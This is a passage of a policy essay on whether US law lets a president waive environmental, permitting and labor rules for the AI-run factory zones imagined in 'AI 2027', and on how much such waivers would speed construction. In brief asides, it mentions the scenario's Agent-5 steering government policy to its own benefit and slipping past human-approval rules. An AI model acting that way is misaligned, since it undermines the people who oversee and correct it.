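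Owning the land would let the government do something like the latter without waiting for Congress. It can write conditions into a lease, as Biden's order did when it required tests of the models on each site. The Energy Department could ask Brookfield's future tenants for safety evaluations, security standards or access for inspectors, and refuse to sign without them. It would have to decide soon, because a lease of ten years or more will be much harder to change once a company has spent $100 billion on the site.

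## Emergency and defense powers: what a president can waive

Leasing federal land lifts few rules, so a government that wanted the zones in AI 2027 would need the power to waive the rules. American presidents have no general power to do that, even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

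Under the National Emergencies Act (*50 U.S.C. § 1621*, reproduced by Counsel Stack), declaring a national emergency only activates special powers that Congress has already written into other laws, and the president has to name the provisions he is using. Each of those laws has its own trigger and limits, so what "red tape is waived" could mean in the United States depends on which of them a president invokes.

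### The energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14156. One of his reasons was the demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology" (Federal Register, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency*, 2025). A year later he extended the emergency through January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026). The emergency covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal energy, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar.

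The order tells agencies to use whatever "lawful emergency authorities" they already have, including emergency procedures for wetlands permits and endangered species consultations, and to act "consistent with applicable law". It does not waive any requirements itself.

Trump's 2025 energy emergency declaration invokes Section 2808 of the military code, which lets the defense secretary build "without regard to any other provision of law" during some national emergencies. The provision covers only military construction paid for with existing military construction money, and the emergency must require the use of the armed forces. Trump used it for the border wall in his first term, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the wall did not qualify, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. A private robot factory would be even harder to describe as military construction. No energy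 project seems to have gone ahead under the provision since 2025.

The Interior Department used the order the most. In April 2025 it announced shorter reviews under NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act. It said environmental assessments that could take a year would take about 14 days, and full impact statements would take at most 28. The following month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after a review of less than two weeks.

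The Department of the Interior (2025) says in its FAQ that the procedures do not bypass existing laws, and that the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and state and local rules still apply. Companies must request the faster treatment, and solar and wind projects can't get it. A gas plant serving a data center on public land might qualify, but the data center itself would not, because the list covers only energy and minerals.

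These reviews speed up a legal duty without waiving it, though that description barely fits a 28-day impact statement. The department takes no public comments on smaller projects, and state and tribal historic officials get seven days to respond. Four weeks leaves no time for new field surveys, so officials must rely on existing studies, many of which the applicant will have paid for. If a new survey would have changed the decision, the people living nearby have lost much of what the law was meant to give them.

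### Power plants that may break their permits

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act comes closer to a real waiver. It lets the Energy Department order power plants to run or require temporary grid connections during a war or an emergency caused by an electricity shortage, a sudden increase in demand, or certain other conditions. If obeying the order means breaking an environmental law, the company can't be punished for it. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the department can renew it any number of times, as the National Law Review explains in *Michigan v. DOE*.

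The department issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, mostly for storms, floods and extreme temperatures, and has issued 61 in the last two years. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) counts more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 that delayed the retirement of power plants.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was a week from closing in May 2025 when the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged replacement power, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups went to court, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the order in September 2026. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) describes section 202(c) as a power for immediate shortfalls that the states can't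 or won't deal with.

The department first cited possible shortages in summer 2025, but the assessment it relied on showed enough power for normal peak demand. It later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The judges thought this was even less of an emergency, because states and grid operators routinely plan for such risks.

The court's reasoning matters for the race argument, which also predicts dangers some years away. A claim that China will have far more robots by 2030 closely resembles the five-year claim that failed. However, the court also allowed that an emergency can exist before the harm arrives. Its example was a decaying nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years without immediate action, which the state refused to take. A president could make the same argument about a power shortage that held back AI, since power plants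 take years to build, but would have to show that the states were refusing to act. That is difficult when many of them are competing for data centers.

Despite the ruling, the department issued a seventh order for Campbell on November 13, and the plant's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (2026). FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026) reports that the department now cites the cold weather of early 2026 as evidence that the Midwest needs the plant. The seventh order runs to February 12, 2027, by which time orders that Congress limited to 90 days each will have kept the plant available for almost 21 months.

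Some of the orders concern data centers directly. The department cited possible future data center demand when it ordered Orlando's city utility to keep running a coal plant it had planned to convert to gas, according to Dorsey's *June Energy Law Month in Review*. In Maryland, the department let a generating unit exceed a state limit of 438 hours a year on fuel oil. The grid operator had asked state and federal regulators to change the limit, but they said the process would be lengthy, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026). The unit can exceed the limit only in defined grid emergencies, and its owner must still pay emission fees and buy any required offsets.

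That Maryland order did waive a pollution limit, partly because the normal process was slow. But it applies to one existing unit, for hours the operator must report. Section 202(c) doesn't authorize the department to approve a new factory or let a builder proceed without a construction permit.

Emergency powers can also burden AI companies. In October 2026 the Department of Energy let the mid-Atlantic grid operator call on backup generators as a last resort for four days (*Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the order let the operator direct large customers to switch to their own backup power. Many data centers keep diesel generators for backup, so they would give up grid power to protect other customers, and their neighbors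 would breathe the exhaust.

Trump declared another emergency in August 2026 to add rules. Executive Order 14421 lets the energy secretary block foreign-made grid equipment that poses a security risk, and it names China and Iran as threats. Mondaq's *DOE Seeks Public Comment On Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order cites growing electricity demand from AI. If American factories can't replace the banned equipment quickly, new data centers could wait longer for power. Competition with China has therefore given the government reasons to both tighten and loosen regulation of the AI supply chain.

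### Exemptions for toxic air pollution and endangered species

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants such as mercury for up to two years, and can renew the exemption. He has to determine that the technology to meet the limit isn't available and that the exemption is in the national security interest.

No president seems to have used this power before April 2025, when Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from a 2024 rule. That July he added chemical manufacturers, iron ore processors and companies that sterilize medical equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set up an email address where companies could ask for exemptions. Environmental groups sued, arguing among other things that the technology needed to comply plainly existed. When it wrote the coal rule, the EPA estimated that more than 90 percent of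 the affected capacity already met the rule's limit on soot.

The president's waiver power could reach private industry anywhere in the country, including factories that supply data centers. It might also cover the formaldehyde from a data center's gas turbines. But it applies only to toxic pollutants, so the turbines would still have to meet their limits on smog-forming gases, and the owner would need a permit before starting construction.

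The Endangered Species Act has a stronger clause. A committee of senior officials can exempt a federal action from the duty not to jeopardize a species, and it must do so if the defense secretary finds an exemption necessary for national security. Fist and Datta at IFP wanted to use this clause for AI data centers. In March 2026 the committee applied it for the first time, to oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the finding. In his energy emergency order, Trump had already told the committee to meet at least quarterly.

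No one has used the clause for a data center. If Hegseth did, the committee would have to grant the exemption. But it would lift only the species rules, and only where a federal agency was involved.

The president also has some power to exempt federal facilities from pollution laws when this is in the country's "paramount interest." Presidents have done so every year since the 1990s for a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, to keep its hazardous waste records confidential. These exemptions cover federal agencies, so a private tenant like Brookfield probably couldn't rely on one.

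### The Defense Production Act and defense facilities

The Defense Production Act gives a president more control over industry than any of these laws, but mostly through orders and money. In March 2026, Trump let the Energy Department use the act to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. A later order gave the interior and energy secretaries independent authority over energy production and construction, alongside the commerce secretary, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act*.

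On April 20, 2026, Trump also issued five determinations under section 303 of the act, covering grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum. In the one on large energy projects, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), he blames "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" for industry's inability to meet the country's needs. The argument for zones is very similar, but Trump responded by authorizing purchases and financial support, and did not lift any of the regulations behind the delays.

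In the determination, Trump waived requirements in the Defense Production Act itself, as the Sabin Center's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) confirms. Normally, for example, a president must notify Congress of an industrial shortfall and wait 30 days before committing more than $50 million to fix it. The waiver therefore removed a check on the president's spending, but builders still need the same permits.

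Foley notes in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* that the determinations do not require companies to do anything. President Biden issued similar determinations in June 2022, also for transformers and other grid equipment. Neither president claimed in the determinations that federal lending under the act could ignore NEPA, the reading that Fist and Datta had hoped a court might accept.

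Executive Order 14299, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes the most explicit link between AI and national defense, though it is mainly about nuclear reactors. It directs the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centers that are located at Energy Department sites, or that work with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. The power equipment that serves those data centers could then count as defense critical electric infrastructure.

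Under the Federal Power Act, that label matters mainly after an attack or a severe solar storm. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to protect or restore power to such facilities, for 15 days at a time. A designated data center might keep power while others lost it, but the label would not exempt it from environmental or labor law.

The order's nuclear provisions go further and require the Army to have a reactor running on a domestic base by September 30, 2028. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not those the military operates for its own use, so the Army would oversee safety. The reactor would still be subject to safety rules, but a department that badly wants it by a fixed date may judge it more leniently. A company selling reactor power commercially would generally still need the commission's license.

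### The border wall as a model

Congress once gave an official the power to waive nearly every law for a construction project. Section 102(c) of a 1996 immigration act originally let the government waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to build border barriers. By 2004, objections from California's coastal regulators were holding up the last few miles of a 14-mile fence near San Diego. Congress responded in the REAL ID Act of 2005 by letting the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary, "in such Secretary's sole discretion", considers necessary to build the barriers and roads quickly.

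The secretary of homeland security can waive laws for border barriers by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, without declaring an emergency, studying the effects or proving that a law would have caused a delay. In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 federal laws along about 470 miles of border, including NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, and laws that protect Native American graves and religious freedom. He also waived state and local rules on the same subjects. Later secretaries from both parties have used the power. The Biden administration waived 26 laws in Starr County, Texas, in 2023, and Secretary Kristi Noem issued several new waivers in 2025.

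Opponents have had little success in court, largely because Congress restricted what they could argue. They may claim only that a waiver violates the Constitution, must sue within 60 days, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which has repeatedly declined to hear these cases. A Native American tribe, El Paso County and environmental groups argued that Congress can't give one official the power to cancel laws. Federal judges in Texas, Washington and California disagreed, finding that Congress had set a clear enough purpose. Some added that Congress can delegate more freely on border security, where the president already has constitutional authority.

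The border waiver is the nearest thing in American law to "red tape is waived", but it would not help a robot factory because it covers only barriers and roads near the border, and no secretary can extend it to other projects. The judges' reasoning also might not apply to an industrial zone. A fence is a single kind of structure with a narrow purpose, whereas a zone of factories could include any industry, operate for decades and injure thousands of workers. A government could reply that an arms race with China concerns national defense at least as much as a border fence does. The Supreme Court might accept that argument, but the border cases don't settle the question.

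### Labor law

None of the 2025 and 2026 orders waives a labor rule for AI construction, and there is no public record of any other federal act doing so. Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended its labor criteria for federal sites, but those criteria were not laws.

A president who wanted to relax labor rules would find the powers scattered across several statutes:

| Law | What the government can do | Main limit |
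|---|---|---|
| Davis-Bacon Act (prevailing wages) | The president can suspend it during a national emergency | Covers federal construction contracts |
| Fair Labor Standards Act (minimum wage and overtime) | No emergency power to suspend it | Congress would have to change it |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | The labor secretary can grant exemptions to avoid "serious impairment of the national defense" | Requires a hearing, and a six-month limit applies unless workers receive notice and a chance to be heard |
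| Taft-Hartley Act (strikes) | The president can seek a court order that stops a strike for up to 80 days | The strike must threaten national health or safety |
| Federal labor relations law | The president can remove bargaining rights at agencies that do security work | Covers only federal employees |

Four presidents have suspended the Davis-Bacon Act. Franklin Roosevelt did so for a few weeks in 1934, Richard Nixon for about a month in 1971 to slow the rise in construction wages, George H.W. Bush after hurricanes in 1992, and George W. Bush for two months after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Trump would hardly need a new emergency to suspend it too, but he would have to invoke the Act's suspension provision specifically.

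Suspending the act would make little difference to AI companies, since it probably doesn't cover privately funded data centers, even on federal land. A suspension would matter more for factories whose federal subsidies carry the same wage rule, if it applied to them. In any case, builders are short of electricians, so they would struggle to hire them for less.

The safety exemption could have a broader effect because it applies to private employers everywhere. The labor secretary could in principle decide that the national defense required robot factories to operate without certain safety standards. He would have to hold a hearing, where workers and unions could question whether rules on guard rails or exposure to fumes were really impeding national defense. If inspectors couldn't understand an AI's designs, this exemption would be the simplest existing way to end their review of those designs.

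Governments have also weakened safety law without using the exemption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal safety officials stopped enforcing safety rules at the World Trade Center site because the work seemed so urgent. They advised employers instead of fining them, though employers' legal duties had not changed. Many workers went without proper masks, and thousands later became ill.

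The Defense Production Act can put similar pressure on safety rules. In April 2020 Trump used it to keep meatpacking plants open while the coronavirus was spreading among their workers. He did not suspend safety law, and the government later fined one South Dakota plant, where four workers had died, about $13,500. In 2022 a House subcommittee reported that lawyers for the meat company Tyson had drafted a version of the order and sent it to officials. Like Agent-5, Tyson was advising the government on a measure that would benefit it.

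Trump's largest use of national security powers against labor protections was Executive Order 14251, signed in March 2025, which ended collective bargaining at federal agencies with roughly a million employees. The law allows this only at agencies that have intelligence, investigative or national security work as a primary function. The order covered the Energy Department, the EPA and the Bureau of Land Management, among many others.

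Unions sued, and judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the order at first. They noted that the White House had publicly criticized the unions for opposing Trump's agenda, which suggested retaliation. Appeals courts then let the government carry out the order while the cases continued, partly because they deferred to the president's judgment about national security. In December 2025 the House voted 231 to 195 to restore bargaining rights, but the bill also needed Senate approval.

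The order affects many of the officials who review data centers, but not the people who build them. Those officials now have less protection if they resist pressure to approve a project. The order also shows how courts may treat a security claim. Judges in the Campbell case closely examined what Congress meant by an emergency, while appeals courts in the bargaining cases were much more reluctant to question the president's own finding. A company seeking a durable waiver would therefore prefer a law under which the president's finding triggers the waiver.

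### What Congress would have to pass

A president who used every existing power at once could offer a factory federal land, shorten its NEPA review, exempt it from endangered species rules and some toxic pollution limits, lend it money and give its equipment orders priority. The factory would still need a state air permit, a wetlands permit if it filled more than the allowed area, and a license if it ran a commercial reactor. It would also still have to pay its employees at least the minimum wage. Congress would need to pass a new law to allow anything like the "zero red tape" that Kokotajlo described.

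Judging by the border statute, that law could be short. Congress could let an official waive any legal requirement if he considered the waiver necessary to build and operate AI-run factories inside marked zones. Including operation matters because the border power covers only construction, while most labor and pollution rules apply for as long as a factory runs. The law would also have to override state and local rules explicitly. The draft Freedom Cities Act could serve as a starting point.

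A narrower version could name the laws it covered. One that lifted NEPA and the wetlands rules but kept wage and safety protections would probably win more votes in Congress. Unions backed the permitting act of December 2026, which did not change labor law. A bill that let an official waive the safety rules would lose those unions' support and perhaps the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

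A waiver could not override the Constitution. The government would still have to pay owners whose land it took, and courts would still hear claims that it had denied someone due process. If a factory's pollution made neighboring homes unlivable, their owners might also be able to demand payment.

Congress would need to do less to let an AI run the factory. No general federal law forbids a company from following a computer's instructions about what to build and whom to buy from. But state laws usually require a licensed engineer to approve the plans for large structures, and the law makes human employers responsible for safety. If an AI designed a plant that no engineer understood, an engineer would have to approve the plans anyway, or a legislature would have to drop the requirement. Congress could also require a person to approve major decisions, although such a rule does not restrain Agent-5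 in AI 2027.

Ending the waiver might be the hardest part, because Congress can terminate a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending Trump's energy emergency. A zone law that depended on such a declaration could easily outlast the rivalry that justified it, as the zones do in AI 2027. Congress could avoid this by writing an expiry date into the law, so that a president who wanted to keep the waiver would have to persuade a new majority to pass it again.

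## How much faster would construction go without the rules?

A waiver law would be worth its risks only if rules account for much of the time it takes to build, as AI 2027 and the AI Action Plan both assume. But in 2026, the federal environmental rules that politicians blame most rarely delayed data centers. Most developers were waiting for electricity, and some of that delay came from rules, mostly those of grid operators and states.

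### How long federal reviews take

The latest official figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council, the White House office that oversees NEPA, looked at 1,903 environmental impact statements that agencies finished over those 15 years. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the notice that opens the process to the final document, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41 percent of the 2024 statements took two years or less, the limit Congress set in 2023.

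A few reviews take far longer. Agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A bank lending billions of dollars has to consider the worst case, so the risk of a very long review may deter more projects than one would expect from the median. The council's figures also exclude the time after the final statement. Agencies typically took another 2.8 months to issue a decision, and opponents could then sue.

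In other ways the figures overstate what a waiver would save. They include periods when a review was paused, perhaps because the applicant changed the design or ran short of money. Agencies don't record these pauses consistently, so the council couldn't subtract them. The figures also combine construction projects with rulemakings and plans for managing public land.

About 99 percent of NEPA reviews take one of the shorter forms. The council has no government-wide figures for how long those take, but environmental assessments at the Transportation Department averaged 9.6 months. That average leaves out the slowest assessments because it covers only those that began and ended between 2021 and 2023.

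Many data centers need no federal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that they mostly fall under state and local siting authority and that no single federal requirement applies to all of them. Federal law applies to particular features, such as a new interstate gas pipeline, a nuclear reactor or a site on federal land.

No agency seems to publish a count of data centers that have needed an impact statement, but the number is probably small. NRDC counted more than 35 proposals on public land, while over 4,200 data centers operate in the United States and about 1,600 more projects were waiting for a grid connection in Texas alone.

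Interest groups disagree about how much the reviews matter. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, finds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the Associated General Contractors, a trade body for builders, lists more than a dozen federal statutes and regulatory frameworks and warns that approvals can take years before construction begins. Both groups could be right, because the Center considers federal decisions of every size and the builders are thinking of large projects.

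Large factories are the builders' best examples of rules delaying construction. The memory chip maker Micron announced a huge complex near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 but didn't break ground until January 2026, after a federal environmental impact statement and a state review. The reviews may not explain the whole delay. But a waiver would probably save more time for a new factory on open land than for a typical data center, and the zones in AI 2027 consist mainly of factories.

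### What data centers were waiting for in 2026

A developer can usually build a data center faster than a power company can build the plant to supply it, the Congressional Research Service notes. In some regions, developers wait as long as seven years for a grid connection, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. New power plants wait in a separate queue, and those that started up in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 4.8 years in it, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

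A developer can avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but turbines have become scarce too. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in early 2026 that large turbines took more than five years from order to delivery and smaller ones 18 to 36 months. Buyers worldwide ordered 846 turbines in 2025, up from 399 the year before. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that a manager at one of the main manufacturers also put delivery times at five years. GridLab (2026), a research group, finds that new plants of the most efficient type often can't start running before 2030 or 2031.

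These delivery times weaken Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for powering a 100-gigawatt cluster with gas, which assumed that plants could be ready in about two years. Noble reports that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, so the plants would also cost three times Aschenbrenner's estimate. Waiving the rules for that cluster would now do little to speed up construction, because its owner would still have to wait for turbines.

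Other equipment is also slow to arrive. Delivery times for large power transformers have gone from months to years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. Memory chips are scarce too. The South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire 2026 output. New memory factories take years to build, so exempting data centers would only add buyers for the same chips.

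Skilled workers are scarce too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians in the United States each year through 2034, and an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Suspending safety rules wouldn't increase the number of trained electricians, and more dangerous sites might make recruiting harder.

| What the developer needs | Reported time | What would shorten it |
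|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in some regions | Faster studies, new lines and power plants |
| Large gas turbine | More than 5 years | More castings, factory space and workers |
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | More castings, factory space and workers |
| Environmental impact statement, where one applies | Median of 2.2 years | More staff, narrower reviews or a waiver |
| Environmental assessment, where one applies | 9.6 months on average for transport projects | More staff, narrower reviews or a waiver |

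Grid connection offers the best support for the idea that rules slow construction. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, lists 41 ways to connect large customers faster, many of them changes to procedures. A utility could study a group of requests together, connect a data center in stages, or let it start early if it agrees to use less power when the grid is strained. Some of these changes could take effect within one or two years. The hardest changes involve overlapping federal and state authority.

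Federal regulators have started to push for such changes. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of American demand, to show within 60 days that their rules met five goals for speed and consumer protection. Majkut and colleagues checked each operator's existing rules against each goal and found them plausibly adequate in only 6 of 30 cases.

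Changing these rules wouldn't remove environmental or labor protections. But the rules also decide who pays for new power lines and who loses power first in a shortage, so faster connections can make other customers worse off. Some of the wait would remain, because a region short of power plants can't supply a new data center however quickly it processes the request.

### The Texas pause and local refusals

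A state with welcoming rules can still stop projects, as Texas did in 2026. Texas has the country's fastest-growing data center market, and its tax breaks for developers had grown to more than $1 billion a year, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the grid less than a year after calling Texas the center of American AI.

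On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a connection before any could go ahead. The audit covered finances, ownership, power, water and effects on neighbors. Large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90 percent of that was for data centers. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large customers, called Batch Zero, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). It also stopped letting data centers of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

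Many of the projects in the queue will probably never be built. Developers can apply in several places and build in one, and the state had little information to distinguish serious requests from speculative ones. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data center companies answered when the commission asked about their power and water use. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, needing 66 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, needing 302 gigawatts, from the first study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

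Even the top tier of that smaller total would need almost three-quarters as much power as Texas has ever used at one time. Removing speculative requests can speed up the remaining projects, so an audit like this could eventually shorten the wait. ERCOT later told regulators that 93 percent of 465 projects had answered its questions, a far better response than the earlier survey got, probably because projects that refused would now not get a connection.

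KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers faced delays. The order did not apply to data centers outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to those that generated all their own power. The second exemption gave developers another reason to order gas turbines.

On September 21 Abbott also closed much of that route by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was done. Some construction permits went through anyway, and after environmental groups noticed, the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. It had resumed normal reviews by November 16, eight weeks after the order, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story reprinted by La Nación. One of the first approvals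 was an air permit for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

At the end of November there was still no sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, so many developers could get a permit to build but not a grid connection. ERCOT was due to report on December 10. Abbott had already lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators passed stricter laws.

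New York went further in July 2026 with a one-year statewide halt. A site on federal land may escape a county moratorium like those around Oak Ridge, but being on federal land probably wouldn't have got a data center past the Texas grid pause. A national law could override such refusals. Voters who had lost their say locally might then turn to Congress, as they did over electricity bills in 2026.

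### A timeline for one campus

Suppose a company plans a 1-gigawatt campus with its own gas plant. The turbines take three years to arrive, and the air permit takes one year. If the company orders the turbines and applies for the permit on the same day, abolishing the permit requirement would save no time, because the company would still have to wait for the turbines. If it waits for the permit before ordering the turbines, abolishing the requirement would save a year.

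In practice, a builder generally can't start work on the power plant without the air permit. The table below shows when the site and the turbines are both ready, assuming that foundations and other site work take one year and can't begin until the permit arrives.

| Turbine delivery | Permit | When the company orders | Ready with permit | Ready without permit | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
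| 3 years | 1 year | At the start | 3 years | 3 years | None |
| 3 years | 1 year | After the permit | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | At the start | 5 years | 5 years | None |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | After the permit | 7.2 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.5 years | 1 year | At the start | 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 1.5 years | 2.2 years | At the start | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

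The permit adds the most delay when a company waits for it before ordering equipment, or when the equipment arrives quickly. If a project uses small turbines and needs a full impact statement, a waiver would cut the wait by more than half. About 70 percent of the turbines sold in 2025 were small (under 100 megawatts), but few data centers need a full impact statement.

A company might wait for its permit before ordering turbines because a gas plant of this size costs about $3 billion at Noble's prices, and lenders may not want to finance turbines the company might not be allowed to use. But turbine makers' order books are full for years, so a company that failed to get its permit could probably sell its place in line. A government could also guarantee the deposits, which would save nearly as much time as a waiver and keep the pollution limits in place.

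In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory and ran gas turbines without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. Environmental lawyers later counted as many as 35 turbines there. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit covering 15, and the county health department approved it that July. Waiting for approval first might have added about six months, longer than the construction took.

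But xAI already had a building and could rent turbines immediately, and few developers could do the same for a campus ten times as large. People living nearby, in a part of Memphis with a long history of industrial pollution, breathed the exhaust before any regulator had decided what limits should apply.

### What special economic zones have achieved

Real zones also provide evidence, since governments have lifted rules in some places and not others for decades. In a 2017 review, the World Bank used the brightness of night lights in satellite images to measure the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries. It found that growth was hard to sustain as zones aged, larger zones tended to do better, and the effect of tax breaks and other incentives depended heavily on the country.

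Studies of China find larger gains. The economist Jin Wang (2013) compared Chinese municipalities that received zones at different times and found that a zone raised foreign investment per person by about a fifth. Wages rose more than the local cost of living. Zones created later brought smaller benefits and did more to draw firms away from other places.

Researchers who simply compare places with and without zones overstate the zones' effect, because governments like to put zones where growth is already likely, such as ports and cities near rich neighbors. Shenzhen, for example, borders Hong Kong and might have boomed under many different rules.

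Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) reduced this problem by looking at China's inland provinces, where the central government gave zones to provincial capitals because they were capitals, rather than picking the most promising cities. The result there was similar to the national one, in which a major zone was associated with about 20 percent more economic output. Most of the increase came from extra investment. Capitals may still differ from other cities in ways that helped them grow, but this is stronger evidence than Shenzhen's success alone.

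Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu (2019) looked more closely, comparing areas just inside zone boundaries with areas just outside. After two years, employment inside was nearly 50% higher than it would otherwise have been. Neighboring areas make a good comparison because they share similar roads, ports and customers. However, some of the jobs inside the boundary might otherwise have gone to the neighbors, which would make the zones look more effective than they were.

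A 20 percent gain is large for an ordinary economy, equal to about five years of growth at 3.5 percent a year. In an industry that doubled every year, as Binder and others expect, it would equal little more than three months of growth. The studies also can't separate the effect of lighter rules from the tax breaks, cheap land and new roads that came with them. And the Chinese zones opened a planned economy to private and foreign companies, whereas American companies don't need a zone to operate.

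### If superintelligence removed the other limits

Kokotajlo and his co-authors could accept nearly all of these figures and still defend the zones. Their forecast begins after superintelligence arrives, when the shortages of 2026 might not last. Manufacturers need more castings, factory space and workers, but Noble says turbine technology doesn't seem to be the problem. An AI with millions of robots is supposed to provide what the manufacturers lack.

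The reply's arithmetic is correct. If equipment takes five years and approvals then take one, the rules account for a sixth of the total. If superintelligence cut the equipment time to six months, the rules would account for two-thirds, and waiving them would make construction three times as fast. Even if approvals ran alongside the equipment orders, a company would wait a year instead of six months. At the growth rates in the forecasts, a rival could gain a large lead in those extra six months.

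The reply's weakness is that it assumes AI would speed up the factories but not the regulators, although AI 2027 itself has superintelligent AIs speeding up drug reviews. If AI did the paperwork that quickly, most of the remaining delay would come from field surveys, public hearings and lawsuits. Governments could shorten that delay too by surveying suitable sites before anyone applied to build on them.

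Some technical limits may last longer than the reply assumes. Noble warns that adding new turbine-parts suppliers too quickly can create long-term risks to quality and component life. A superintelligence might design a better turbine blade in minutes, but someone would still have to run it for a long time to learn how it wears out, unless simulations were good enough to trust. A government that waived its safety rules at this stage would remove checks on the new designs people knew least about.

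Several kinds of evidence could help settle this question before anyone builds a zone. If AI is already loosening the technical limits, delivery times for turbines and transformers should fall faster than new factories alone can explain, while approval times stay the same. If approved projects keep waiting for equipment, rules are not yet the main cause of delay. The environmental agency in Texas is issuing permits again, so researchers could count how many permitted data centers start building and find out what holds up the rest.

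The December 2026 permitting act allows a more direct test, because it raised the wetlands limit from half an acre to two. If projects between the old and new limits start finishing much sooner and larger ones don't, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much that rule delayed construction. A company could also put an AI in charge of planning one ordinary factory, under all the usual permits and safety inspections, and record how many days managers waited for officials and how many for parts.
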